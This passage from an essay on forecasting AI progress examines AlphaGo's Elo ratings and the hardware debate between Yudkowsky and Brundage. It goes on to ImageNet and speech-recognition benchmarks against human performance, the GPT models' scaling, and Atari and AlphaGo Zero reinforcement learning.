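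The self-play games also supplied training data for the "value network". Each position was labelled with the side that went on to win, and the network learned to predict the winner from the position alone, which people had been unable to do with a handwritten formula.

During a game, AlphaGo combined both networks in a search. For every move in the tree, the program stored the probability P from the policy network, the number of times N the search had tried the move, and the average result Q of those tries. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of Q plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). After nine tries, a move's bonus falls to a tenth of its initial size, so the search keeps returning to the move only if its results are good.

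When the search reached a new position, the program used the value network to estimate its value and also played the game out quickly to the end. It averaged the two results and used the average to update Q for every move on the path. After many thousands of passes, it played the move that had come out best. The policy network let the program skip most of the 250 moves, and the value network meant it didn't have to search every line to the end of the game.

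### How strong it was

DeepMind tested a version of AlphaGo against the leading Go programs, running it on a single computer with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that run neural networks quickly). It won 499 of 500 games, and still beat the programs when they had four free moves at the start.

The team reported strength on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

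E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score is 50% against an equal opponent, 76% with a lead of 200 points and 91% with a lead of 400. In the *Nature* paper, the single-computer AlphaGo has a rating of 2,890, and Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, has about 1,930. The gap of 960 points gives AlphaGo an expected score of 99.6%, so Crazy Stone should win about one game in 250.

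DeepMind ran AlphaGo on many computers at once for its match against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists the hardware as 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo won all five formal games. They also played five informal games with less time per move, and Fan won two of them. Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* pointed out these losses when most of the press had not. They make it possible to estimate the gap in strength, which can't be done from a 5–0 score because, under the Elo formula, only an infinite lead gives an expected score of 100%. Eight wins in ten games correspond to a lead of about 240 Elo points, although ten games at two speeds are a small sample.

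In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It lost the fourth game after misjudging Lee's 78th move. DeepMind later gave this version an Elo rating of 3,739, about 600 points above the October version's 3,144. Brundage had placed Lee at around 3,500 before the match, and a 239-point lead gives an expected score of 80%, or four games in five. The press reported that the program ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, the largest set-up in the *Nature* paper, but Google later disclosed that the program had used 48 of Google's own chips, tensor processing units.

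### Where the ten years came from

Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that he thought a computer would need about another ten years to beat a top professional. He knew as much about the subject as anyone, but he was one person answering a journalist. A Big Think article that drew on *Wired* attributed the forecast to "experts" and changed it to at least ten years. DeepMind's team wrote in the *Nature* paper that people had thought the feat at least a decade away, and Silver and Hassabis credited the same prediction to unnamed experts. By the time Scientific American published *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, the ten-year forecast had become part of the standard account of the match.

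When Yudkowsky put AlphaGo a decade ahead of trend, he cited DeepMind's authors, who had reported only a belief about when the feat would happen. A trend is a record of past results extended forward, and it can give quite a different date. AlphaGo beat Lee about eight years earlier than Coulom had forecast, but Coulom might have been wrong because he misread the trend.

During the match with Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else without needing the refinements that other Go programmers had built up over the years. He also thought that AI passes through the human range very quickly. By his account, computers and the best human players had been roughly equal for "a week in late January".

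After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had surprised him and at least partly invalidated the post. He suspected that the period in which a program plays better than people but still has flaws they can exploit might be longer than he had thought.

### Brundage's reply

Brundage, who had been working on how to model progress in AI, published his essay on the eve of the Lee match. He thought AlphaGo was impressive but that people should be at least slightly less surprised by it than they were. A small team had built Crazy Stone with modest hardware, while AlphaGo came from one of the world's richest companies, which used a great deal of hardware and more than a dozen of the best researchers. Brundage thought these were two different states of the art, so the difference between them did not measure progress in algorithms.

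His main evidence was an experiment in the *Nature* paper in which DeepMind changed only the hardware AlphaGo played on. Each version had two seconds per move. The last column below applies the Elo formula to the gap between each version and Crazy Stone.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Expected score against Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 81% |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 99.1% |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 99.6% |
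| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 99.7% |
| 1,202 (as against Fan Hui) | 176 | 3,140 | 99.9% |
| 1,920 (largest tested) | 280 | 3,168 | 99.9% |

Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which Brundage described as the difference between amateur and professional play. With one GPU, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. He added that the same algorithms would probably have fallen short of superhuman play ten or twenty years earlier for lack of computing power, and that ten or twenty years later, hardware might have carried them from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

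The table supports him less than this summary suggests. Going from one GPU to 280 added 987 rating points, but 557 of them came from adding the second GPU. The single GPU was probably a bottleneck, since 40 parallel search threads had to share it. On these ratings, AlphaGo running on one computer with two GPUs, far less hardware than a massive cluster, would have beaten Crazy Stone in 99 games out of 100. Crazy Stone ran on only slightly fewer CPUs than that computer, though it used no GPUs.

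Facebook's program darkfmcts3 fits the hardware explanation even less well. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-computer AlphaGo, and reached only 5 amateur dan. It had far fewer CPUs, so the comparison is imperfect, and Brundage said nobody could tell how large AlphaGo's lead would be on equal hardware. He guessed that AlphaGo would still lead, but by much less than the headline comparison implied. The two-GPU result suggests that he underestimated the lead.

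The hardware experiment also leaves out the computing power DeepMind used for training. Even the one-GPU version used networks that had already learned from millions of human moves and extensive self-play, so its rating can't show what a team with fewer resources could have built.

Brundage's other adjustments are harder to put numbers on. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of games on the KGS Go server, and he thought this might account for part of its strength, though he had not checked what data its rivals used. He would have been more impressed by a version trained by self-play alone, which DeepMind said it hoped to build and did build in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. He also pointed to the effort DeepMind had put in, with 15 to 20 people on the project compared with one or two at Facebook. Two of the project's leaders, David Silver and Aja Huang, were specialists in computer Go, and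 the tree search used some features designed by hand for Go. He would have been more struck if DeepMind had applied its Atari-playing algorithm to Go unchanged.

Other teams had already begun to use neural networks. The best version of Facebook's darkforest had climbed two or three grades within a few months to reach 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly held a rank of about 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks. By the time of the announcement, AlphaGo's lead over other programs was therefore smaller than the charts in the *Nature* paper implied, though still large.

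Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to ask experts when computers would master Go. In his view, the claim that experts had expected it to take a decade rested on unscientific and arguably cherry-picked opinions. He had evidence that some people disagreed. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, when a computer would play superhuman Go, and Bowling had said within five years. Brundage and others had also said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would surpass the best humans in four years, which turned out to be one year too early.

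Part of the same complaint applies to Brundage's own examples. Bowling was also one person giving an off-the-cuff answer, and Brundage brought up his remark after learning that AlphaGo had won. Yamashita's forecast deserves more weight because he derived it from data and named a date. But progress slowed after 2011, as Brundage acknowledged, so Yamashita would probably have given a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015. Brundage had not done this calculation, but he doubted that it would have given a date ten or more years away. He allowed that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule.

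According to Alex Champandard, game-AI specialists at a meeting about a year before the victory generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress in Go. Someone who forecast ten years may have correctly judged how hard Go would be for a field of small teams, but not foreseen that Google would enter the field and spend so much on it.

### Testing the trend

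A simple way to measure progress before AlphaGo is to look at the handicap that programs needed to beat strong professionals.

| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Extra stones for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | 8-dan | 9 |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan | 5, then 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan | 4 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan | None |
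| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9-dan | None |

The handicap fell from nine stones in 2008 to four in 2012, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero in 2015. A line from 2008 to the 2013 game reaches zero in 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee between those two dates, which agrees with Yamashita's forecast and means the win did not come ten years early. These are single games, some against professionals well past their prime, so the exact years mean little. But someone who had looked only at 2012 and 2013 would have seen no progress and might well have agreed with Coulom.

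AlphaGo therefore arrived close to the date the longer trend implied, slightly later than a 2011 forecast had predicted. It still looked like a huge jump over other programs, which were far weaker because they had fallen behind the trend.

The later results of those rivals can't settle what would have happened without DeepMind, because DeepMind had published its method in January 2016 and anyone could copy it. The rivals were catching up quickly. The site computer-go.info lists a game in June 2016 in which Zen beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, and one in which Crazy Stone lost to a 3-dan professional without a handicap. That November an improved Zen won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a former champion. Still, in a review that summer of the programs competing with AlphaGo, Chang-Shing Lee (2016) wrote of the "massive barrier" they faced in matching it.

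The most careful work on sudden jumps in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. For each technology, the researchers extended the past rate of progress to the date of a new record, then calculated how many years the progress beyond that trend would have taken at the old rate. If a record stood at 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new invention reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. They counted any jump of more than 10 years as substantial.

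They found at least one such jump in 20 of the 38 trends they examined, having picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. The completed case studies include chess but not Go, so the claim that AlphaGo was a decade ahead of trend does not come from this investigation. In chess, the ratings of the best programs on one long-running list had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Converting AlphaGo's lead into years would be hard to do well because, measured by handicap, Go programs improved by more than a stone a year from 2008 to 2012 and not at all from 2012 to 2013. Depending on which rate is used, a lead of a few stones could represent a few years of progress or an unlimited number.

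Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concluded that computers took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and she dated superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, three games to none.

Three games are too few to prove that the program was the better player, so Grace added an indirect argument. A new version in October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half. The Elo formula gives the same answer, because an 89% score corresponds to a 363-point lead, which offsets the 363-point deficit implied by an 11% score.

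Grace's thirty years and Yudkowsky's week in late January cover different ranges of skill. Grace's range runs from a novice to the world champion, and computers spent most of those years at amateur level. Yudkowsky meant only the top of the range, but even there a week is too short. AlphaGo beat Fan in October 2015 and still lost a game to Lee five months later. By Grace's dating, the last step took about another year.

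### What the hardware reply changes

Brundage's reply weakens but does not eliminate Yudkowsky's evidence for a break in the trend. AlphaGo arrived close to the date that one published extrapolation had given, and unusually high spending explains part of its lead over other programs. Better methods also explain part of the lead, since AlphaGo was far ahead even when it ran on a computer with two GPUs.

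Yudkowsky later made a more defensible version of his claim. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go performance. Its ingredients had built up gradually, but a graph of Go-playing strength would not have shown this. The Issawiki page asks how good DeepMind's second-best attempt had been, which nobody outside the company could answer. If its unpublished versions improved step by step, some of the jump that outsiders saw came from DeepMind's decision about when to publish. The page also asks whether strong programs would have arrived more gradually if they had been profitable. Few people had a commercial reason to build a champion Go program, so one rich company could overtake the whole field. Such a wide gap is less likely where many companies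 compete for a valuable product.

The hardware reply fits well with the MIRI staff's claim about scaling, and Brundage drew a similar lesson. Even after discounting for hardware, data and effort, he took AlphaGo as a sign that deep reinforcement learning could use larger computers and more data, and that a determined team could solve problems that had looked very hard. If a lack of money and hardware had been holding back progress in Go, it may be holding back progress on other tasks too, and a forecaster who ignores future spending will tend to give dates that are too late.

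But "scaling up" has to mean more than playing on a bigger computer, because most of AlphaGo's improvement after its first win came from better networks and better training. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 raised AlphaGo's rating by 278 points, or about 54 for each doubling, and a 54-point lead gives an expected score of only 58%. Between October 2015 and March 2016, AlphaGo gained about 600 points with what DeepMind described as a similar amount of computing power. The version that beat Ke Jie in 2017 was rated 4,858, more than 1,100 points higher again, and ran on a single machine with four of Google's chips, compared with 48 for the version that played Lee.

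## Progress in supervised and unsupervised learning

AlphaGo could practise against itself because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Photographs, phone calls and newspaper articles have neither, and companies had spent decades trying to make machines handle them. Progress in these areas is therefore a better test of whether deep learning is a general method. Karnofsky and Brockman both list image recognition first among recent results.

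### What the 2012 network changed

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowd workers have sorted into over 20,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ImageNet's makers ran on part of the collection from 2010. Each team trained its program on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then ran it on new photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each photograph had one official label even if it showed several things, so the program could make five guesses. Its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%.

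In the first two years, the winning teams hand-designed the features their programs looked for, such as patterns of edges, and trained only a fairly simple classifier on top. The best error rate fell from 28.2% to 25.8%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network that also learned its features from the raw pixels, and achieved an error rate of 16.4%.

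*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with eight layers, five of them convolutional. Units in a convolutional layer apply the same small grid of weights to different patches of the picture, so the network can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place, and it needs far fewer weights. It still had 60 million, enough to memorise the training photographs instead of learning from them. To prevent this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images, and switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each step. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

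The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. Without the Toronto entry, the contest would have shown no progress that year, although the organisers had changed some of the categories since 2011. A rough version of AI Impacts' method gives the size of the jump. If the error had kept falling by 2.4 points a year, as it had the year before, the winner would have reached 23.4%, and the further 7 points would have taken about three more years. This is a break from the trend, but it is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial, and the trend is based on only two contests.

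This lead, unlike AlphaGo's, did not depend on a rich company's hardware. The main training procedure, backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. Krizhevsky and his colleagues thought it had disappointed people then because deep networks needed far more labelled data and computation, and they expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". They say that most vision researchers had assumed no network could learn the task from examples alone, and that a leading conference had rejected a paper by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun because it used such methods. They may have overstated their opponents' stubbornness, since the other teams changed course quickly. Most entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and almost all did in 2014.

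### The person behind the human score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 3.57% for the entry that won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Karnofsky compared this with a trained human's 5.1%, a figure based on one person's results.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that displayed a test photograph beside all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The first annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. The best network of 2014 had an error rate of 6.8% on the same photographs. A second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the correct category in the list. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author, writes that people jokingly call him the "reference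 human" for ImageNet, and that the work required learning a lot about dog breeds.

Five people who had not practised the task did worse still, with a median error of 19%, in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020). On these figures, machines passed untrained people in 2012 and the trained annotator in 2015.

The exact date of the second crossing means little, because the human error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 photographs and has a margin of about one point either way from sampling error alone. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first result below it, 4.94%, which is well inside that margin. The paper cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, because people mostly lost points on fine distinctions, such as those among 120 breeds of dog, and on categories they did not know existed. When Russakovsky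 and colleagues counted a photograph as correct if either annotator had got it right, the human error fell to 2.4%. But the speed of progress doesn't depend on the human error rate, and the winning error fell by seven eighths in five years.

### Speech and translation

The standard test for speech recognition was Switchboard, a set of recorded phone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. By Karnofsky's figures, the switch to deep networks cut this rate by a third in 2011 alone, from about 24% to 16%. It then fell by about a sixth a year, to about 8% by 2015.

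In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system matched professional transcribers, with an error rate of 5.8% compared with 5.9%. They had added the test calls to a commercial transcription firm's weekly work without flagging them, so the human figure reflects the care transcribers take in their ordinary work. The difference of 0.1 points is about 21 words in a test of 21,400.

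IBM's researchers doubted the human figure. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired three people to transcribe the Switchboard calls and had a fourth check their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 5.5% for IBM's system. On CallHome, a set of looser conversations between friends and relatives, the same person's error rate was 6.8% and the system's was 10.3%. Saon and colleagues thought Switchboard made the machines look better than they were, because 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training recordings.

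The human error rate is uncertain too. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that human transcribers also write the "correct" transcripts of such calls, so part of anyone's error rate is disagreement with another listener. Microsoft's claim of parity therefore holds against ordinary professional work on one kind of call. Machines were close to careful transcribers on Switchboard and well behind them on CallHome.

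The two teams' designs are better evidence for generality than their scores. Both teams used residual networks, the design that He and colleagues had used to win the image-labelling contest in December 2015. They turned the sound into a grid of frequencies over time and processed it much as they would a picture. Within a year of winning the image contest, the design had helped set a record in speech, which is what we would expect if the general-method premise were true.

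Translation is harder to score. In 2016 Google replaced its translation system, which stitched together stored phrases, with a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors on several popular language pairs, as judged by people who compared the outputs side by side. That is a larger share of errors than the Toronto network removed in 2012, but Google compared the new system with its own older product rather than the best research system. On BLEU, the usual automatic score, which counts overlaps with a reference translation, the new system roughly equalled or modestly beat other published results.

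### Constantin's trends and the choice of axis

In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin asked whether deep learning had beaten the earlier trend in each field, a stricter test than whether scores had risen. She found clear breaks from the trend in image and speech recognition but none in strategy games, since much more powerful hardware had produced only roughly linear gains in Elo rating. Atari games had no earlier record for comparison, and in translation, human ratings and BLEU scores gave conflicting results.

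In other language tasks, Constantin found steady progress, little of it due to deep learning. The best programs for solving verbal analogies had reached the level of an average US college applicant without it. Researchers first applied neural networks to question answering in 2014, and the results did not clearly improve on the best methods of 2013. An older statistical method was still the best at judging whether one passage paraphrases another. Constantin speculated that deep learning suited sensory data such as images and sound, and might lack whatever people use to handle concepts and symbols. She saw no evidence that the algorithms of the time would lead to general AI in the near future.

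Constantin had also written that progress in image recognition was slowing as it approached human accuracy. Readers persuaded her that this was an artefact of her chart. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a chart of accuracy has to level off as programs approach perfection, however quickly they improve. In a follow-up post, she plotted the negative logarithm of the error instead. On this chart, halving the error always moves the line up by the same amount, whether the error falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Image recognition now seemed to improve along a roughly straight line, with a jump in 2012.

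How fast progress appears in the contest results depends heavily on the axis used to measure it. The 2017 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The last three columns are calculated from the error rates. The organisers changed some categories in 2011 and 2012, so the earliest comparisons are approximate.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in error, points per year | Share of errors removed per year | Photographs per error |
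|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 15 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 21% | 44 |

An accuracy chart reflects the third column, with a large jump in 2012 and mostly smaller gains afterwards. A logarithmic chart reflects the fourth column, where 2012 begins a period of fast progress but is not its fastest year. A chart of the number of photographs per error curves upwards until 2015. The same results can therefore support a claim that progress was slowing, steady or accelerating.

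Which axis to use depends on what the forecaster wants to know. For sorting holiday pictures, the number of mistakes per hundred matters, and most of the benefit had arrived by 2014. A self-driving car interprets thousands of images in a row and needs long runs without an error, so the later gains matter more.

On every axis, progress sped up sharply in 2012 and slowed after 2015. Constantin was therefore right to withdraw her claim about the years she had studied, though a slowdown did follow. Part of that slowdown may come from errors in the test's labels. Russakovsky and colleagues thought that the official label was wrong for 2 of the 204 photographs that both annotators had labelled. If about 1% of all labels are wrong, even a perfect program would have an error of about 1%, and a winner at 2.25% has removed more of the avoidable errors than the table shows. On that assumption, the share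 of errors removed each year after 2015 rises from 21% to about 30%, which is still lower than in the two years before. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

### Learning without labels

All these systems needed people to supply the answers. IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech before anyone checked it. At that pace, the nearly 2,000 hours of calls in IBM's training data would have taken one full-time worker about 13 years, though most of the actual transcripts came from a quicker method. Many skills have no such store of labelled examples, which is why Karnofsky singled out unsupervised learning in 2016 as a problem that could slow progress dramatically. LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, thought it was the main thing AI was missing. In talks that year he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of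 it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry.

The method that worked was one of the simplest, predicting the next word. Researchers call a network trained this way a language model. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came gives the probability of the whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The training error for each word is −ln P. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of 50%, the error is 0.69, and if it gave 5%, the error is 3.0. Training shrinks the average of these errors, and a page of 300 words supplies about 300 exercises that nobody had to label. (Real systems predict word fragments, but the principle is the same.)

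Predicting words well can require much more than grammar. A model needs some geography to finish "The capital of Hungary is". It needs division to finish "They split the 40-euro bill four ways, so each of them paid", and translation to continue a French sentence followed by "in English, this means". A single training goal could therefore produce many skills, as long as the network was large enough and was trained on enough text, though nobody knew in 2016 how many, or how advanced they would be.

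### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI tested the idea with a series of models called GPT. The models used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017.

Radford and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained the first GPT model on about 7,000 unpublished books, then on labelled examples of twelve tasks, such as answering exam questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier result on nine of the twelve, often against systems that researchers had designed for that task alone. What the model learned from the books helped it answer exam questions, but each task still needed its own labelled examples and its own retrained copy of the model. This appears to be the model "which learns from an open dataset of books" that Brockman mentioned to Congress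 in the month the paper came out.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights, about 13 times as many as its predecessor, and was trained on 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford and colleagues tested it on tasks without any further training. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. On questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and its translations were poor. Still, its ability to translate from French at all was surprising, because the team had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training text.

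In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, which enlarged the design to 175 billion weights. A user could put a few worked examples into the text and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. It answered 71% of a set of trivia questions correctly, slightly ahead of a system that had trained on such questions and could look up documents. It added two-digit numbers without error and got about 80% of three-digit sums right, but under 10% of five-digit ones. The team searched the training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. But it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

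GPT-3 used few new ideas beyond those in GPT-2 but had more than a hundred times as many weights, which fits the MIRI staff's claim about scaling.

In 2026, developers still begin with this kind of training when they build language models, but they now add a lot of reinforcement learning. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of the set. Progress on open-ended work is less clear. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions from machine learning. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting studies.

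### How far language supports the premise of generality

Constantin's reading of the language results was reasonable in January 2017 but out of date within about two years. Image and speech recognition had shown that one method could learn many tasks if researchers retrained it for each. GPT-3, a single trained network, could attempt many tasks nobody had trained it for, which is much closer to what "general" means in AGI.

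Before the results came in, Karnofsky had publicly named unsupervised learning as a place where progress might stop, so this evidence also avoids the problem of choosing surprises after the fact. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster had thought in 2016 that unsupervised learning had a 60% chance of going well by 2020 if few breakthroughs remained before AGI, and a 20% chance if many did. Its success would triple her odds that few remained and raise her forecast of AGI within 20 years from 18% to 27%, a larger increase than the Go win produced. But most of this evidence came too late for the four texts. Only Brockman had seen even the first GPT, so later results have supported the premise of generality better than the texts' own evidence did.

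Language models brought the unsupervised learning that LeCun had asked for, but he thinks it is the wrong kind. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He has a stake in this view because he left Meta in 2025 to start a company that pursues an alternative, but he had made the same argument for years before that.

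One of his reasons is that errors accumulate. If each word has a 1% chance of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, a 100-word answer stays on course 37% of the time and a 500-word answer less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the model can't recover fits current models poorly. They often correct mistakes in their own working, and could hardly solve research-level mathematics problems otherwise.

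His argument about data is stronger. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. No person could read that text in a thousand lifetimes. He infers that most of what people know about the physical world is never written down, and that a machine has to learn it by predicting what will happen in a scene rather than which word comes next. Critics reply that much of the visual data is repetitive and that people blind from birth reason well, but neither point explains why a child needs so little language to learn to speak.

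The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their replies. When one islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a stick or a bear. GPT-2 answered that question with nonsense. Later models give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction, though Bender and Koller could still deny that the models understand what they write. A forecaster can leave that dispute open, since most definitions of AGI concern what a machine can do. LeCun's objection directly affects the forecast, because some definitions, such as the Grace survey's, include physical work,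 and success at text tasks is weak evidence that a machine can do such work.

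## Reinforcement learning beyond Go, and whether general methods make general systems

In January 2016, Yudkowsky had two examples of general learning methods: AlphaGo and an earlier DeepMind program that played Atari games. Both used reinforcement learning.

People in this debate have used "general" for three claims. A method is general if developers can use it for many tasks, even if they have to train a new network for each one. A system is general if one trained network does many tasks. Transfer means that practice at one task makes a system better at another. A driving school that can teach people to drive cars, lorries or buses has a general method. A driver with all three licences is a general system, and if knowing how to drive a lorry helped her learn to drive a bus, that was transfer.

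Whether a forecast requires a general system depends on how it defines its target. Thousands of narrow systems, each trained for one job, could in principle meet the definition in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which concerns only what machines can do collectively. AGI in Karnofsky's sense must be a general system. Transfer between jobs mostly affects the date, because without it developers must set up separate training for every job.

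### Atari games from the screen

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the same network design and learning procedure for seven games. The program received the screen's pixels, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible joystick moves. The researchers did not give it the rules or identify the shapes on the screen.

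Two tricks helped the same procedure work across games. Successive frames look almost identical, so a network that trained on them in order would keep adapting to its most recent play. The team instead stored the last million frames and trained on random samples of them. They also counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would suit games scored in single points and games scored in thousands. But this meant the program couldn't tell a small gain from a large one.

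The Atari program beat earlier learning programs at six of the seven games it was tested on and an expert human player at three. The 2015 version played 49 games with the same settings, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* described it as working "out of the box". By March 2016, according to Brundage, the median score across games was well above the human level, and the mean was about six times the human level. The mean was so much higher because programs scored many times the human level at a few games.

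All this is good evidence that the method is general, but it is no evidence of a general system, because DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each game. Even a small change to a game could make such a network fail. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at Vicarious, a company with a commercial interest in a rival approach, trained a deep network to play Breakout. When they moved the paddle slightly up the screen, a change a person would hardly have noticed, the network's score collapsed.

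The method failed on some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key before scoring anything. A program that starts with random moves almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from, and the 2015 program scored zero. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) reports progress from starting practice at points saved in human games, help that most other games hadn't needed. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no single method succeeded at all 57 games in the standard collection until 2020, and that method used an extra controller to manage the learning.

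### Go without human games, then chess and shogi

The original AlphaGo began by copying human moves. DeepMind wanted to do without this stage because, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero*, human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems. The new program began with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how this works. For each position, a single network outputs a probability p for every move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A tree search then makes 1,600 passes through possible continuations, guided by the network. The share of passes that go to each move, π, is usually a better guide than p, because the search has looked ahead. When the game is over, the training program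 adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards the actual result z. It does this by reducing the error

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search spends 70% of its passes on it. Training raises the 20%. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training raises v too. The next search then starts from a better network and finds better moves, which the network can learn to imitate in turn.

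After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. The team also trained an identical network on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within a day. Part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from borrowing the residual network design that had won the 2015 image-labelling contest. In a comparison of network designs, this added over 600 Elo points.

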